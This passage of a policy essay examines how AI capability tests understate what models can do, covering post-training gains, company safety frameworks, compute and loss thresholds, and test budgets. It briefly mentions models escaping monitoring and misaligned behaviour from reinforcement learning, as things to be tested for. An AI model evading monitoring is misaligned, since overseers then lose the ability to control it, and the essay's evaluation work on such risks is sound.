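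total gain = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

For October 2023, the totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000. Multiplying the totals directly would give more than 800 million, so the result depends heavily on the formula's exponents, which are based on a guess that each further kind of addition has 0.6 times the exponent of the previous one.

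With that guess, the total gain had grown about 10-fold a year since 2020. Other values that the three considered defensible gave between 4-fold and 40-fold growth a year. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a buffer equivalent to six times the compute. Later additions would use up that buffer in a little over nine months at 10-fold growth, about 16 months at 4-fold growth, and less than six months at 40-fold growth.

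Lifland and colleagues didn't want anyone to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They described much of the work as guesswork and asked for experiments that combine additions on a fixed model, which hardly anyone had published. They also came to doubt that compute-equivalent gain was a good measure. They expected some limits to hold, for example that no practical set of additions would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

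Their data ended before reasoning models appeared, so the growth rate may no longer apply. Their recommendation to forecast scores on specific tasks directly has held up better. AISI's curves now make that possible for extra tokens, but nobody can draw such a curve for a tool that doesn't exist yet.

### What the rules require

Company policies have dealt with capability gains after testing by leaving a margin, testing again, or trying to imitate a capable attacker in the tests. Besides its sixfold buffer, Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, an interval Anthropic lengthened to six months in October 2024. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for testing with the highest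 capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available.

Using the best available scaffold shrinks the gap on the day of the test but doesn't account for scaffolds that people write later. Retesting limits how long people rely on an outdated result. In six months, additions gain a factor of about 3.2 at the tenfold growth rate, which is well within a sixfold buffer, but they gain 6.3 at the 40-fold rate, which exceeds it.

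The European Union's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what realistic attackers could do with the model. They must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that the tests missed and for improvements after the tests. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

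METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation include a useful check that takes little effort. Testers read the failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones that a determined user could fix, such as refusals and formatting errors. Formatting errors lowered GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF.

Most companies' written commitments are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company may test more thoroughly than its score suggests. Companies may also have revised their policies since.

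One of the companies' weakest areas was defining how much risk they would accept. All 12 scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company can't leave a sensible margin below a threshold it hasn't defined. Stelling and colleagues also point out that better scaffolds can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same, so companies need to keep checking the safeguards too.

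California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This lets outsiders enforce a company's promises, but it may also discourage precise ones, because a promise to test with 50 million tokens is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" elicitation.

### Published evaluations that test older models

Governments and journalists also learn about AI from academic papers, where the gaps are often larger. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. It used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by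 about 4 points a year.

Those figures rely partly on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text reported when testing took place. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was just 3.5 points. There is a lag in both groups, but its size is uncertain.

About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% said whether the reasoning mode was on. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may be unable to find out that the researchers tested a small, already superseded model without tools or reasoning.

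Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls combine. If nine choices, such as the model, the prompt and the tools, each preserve 90% of what the best system could do, a test captures 0.9^9, or 39%, of that performance. At 95% each, it captures 63%. Gringras and Salahshoor admit that treating the shortfalls as independent is a simplification. They didn't rerun any of the studies with better models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. Some would presumably stand, because a better model can fail at the same task.

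### Training-compute thresholds

Governments can't test every model, so some laws use training compute to decide which ones need attention. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, without any elicitation.

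On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) says the total includes post-training and worries that international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters would miss such models. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, a regulator who looked only at models above 10^26 operations would have missed several of the year's most capable ones.

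IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has favoured a lower training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also argued that rules should consider a model's actual abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

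A lower threshold helps only for a while. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Forethought estimated, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one will take 10^25 in about two years. Counting test-time compute toward the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result wrote 130 billion tokens. Even if their model used a trillion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, writing those tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of 10^26.

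OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on AI progress based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would repeat the forecasters' mistake of judging a system by its base model.

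According to Anthropic's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the company's internal capability index (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are approximate because Anthropic ran the models with different test settings and each company measures loss on its own text.

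Kaplan also expects companies to get around such a limit. They could adjust training so that the reported loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would keep loss as one measure and add tests of the finished model's general ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and its contribution to AI research.

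Training compute is still useful for deciding who has to run tests. Very few organisations can train a model with 10^25 operations, and a regulator can identify most of them in advance. But a model below that threshold may also be dangerous, so a leading developer should have to test its smaller models too.

### The case against larger tests

Large budgets cost less than one might expect. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt in the March study cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model, which is trivial for a company that spends millions on training and affordable for a government. Longer tasks cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens, and at that rate a billion-token attempt would cost about $2,300.

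Testers can also look for the budget at which more tokens stop being worthwhile. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because short attempts rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, and then rises again as failing attempts use more tokens. An attacker who wants value for money would choose the budget where it is lowest. A tester who stopped there could still miss the hardest tasks the model can do.

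AISI's illustration shows how a cheap test can mislead. In it, an attempt with 2 million tokens costs 40 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, while one with 50 million costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. The short attempts therefore cost $8 per success and the long ones about $33. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, an attacker can't solve the others with more short attempts, even though these cost less per success. The tester has to look at results task by task to see whether this is the case.

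A more serious objection is that AISI's June study gave a model credit for a task if any of its submissions was right, even in runs without feedback on which one was right. That amounts to giving the model a perfect verifier. Counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback lowered scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback during the attempt mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

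Being told which answer is right inflates scores for some dangerous capabilities more than others. An attacker who tries to break into a computer can usually see whether it worked, so the feedback in a hacking exercise is fairly realistic, though a failed attempt on a real network may alert a defender. In biology, an attacker may not learn that an answer is wrong until weeks of laboratory work have failed, so scores that rely on this feedback deserve much less weight.

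Even a realistic score can overstate the harm, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests. This is a good reason to test people as well as models. A health ministry, for example, needs a trial with beginners to learn how many of them a model would help this year. Models still need to be tested just as thoroughly, because a company that wants to release a model's weights needs to know the most that a skilled, well-funded user could get out of the model.
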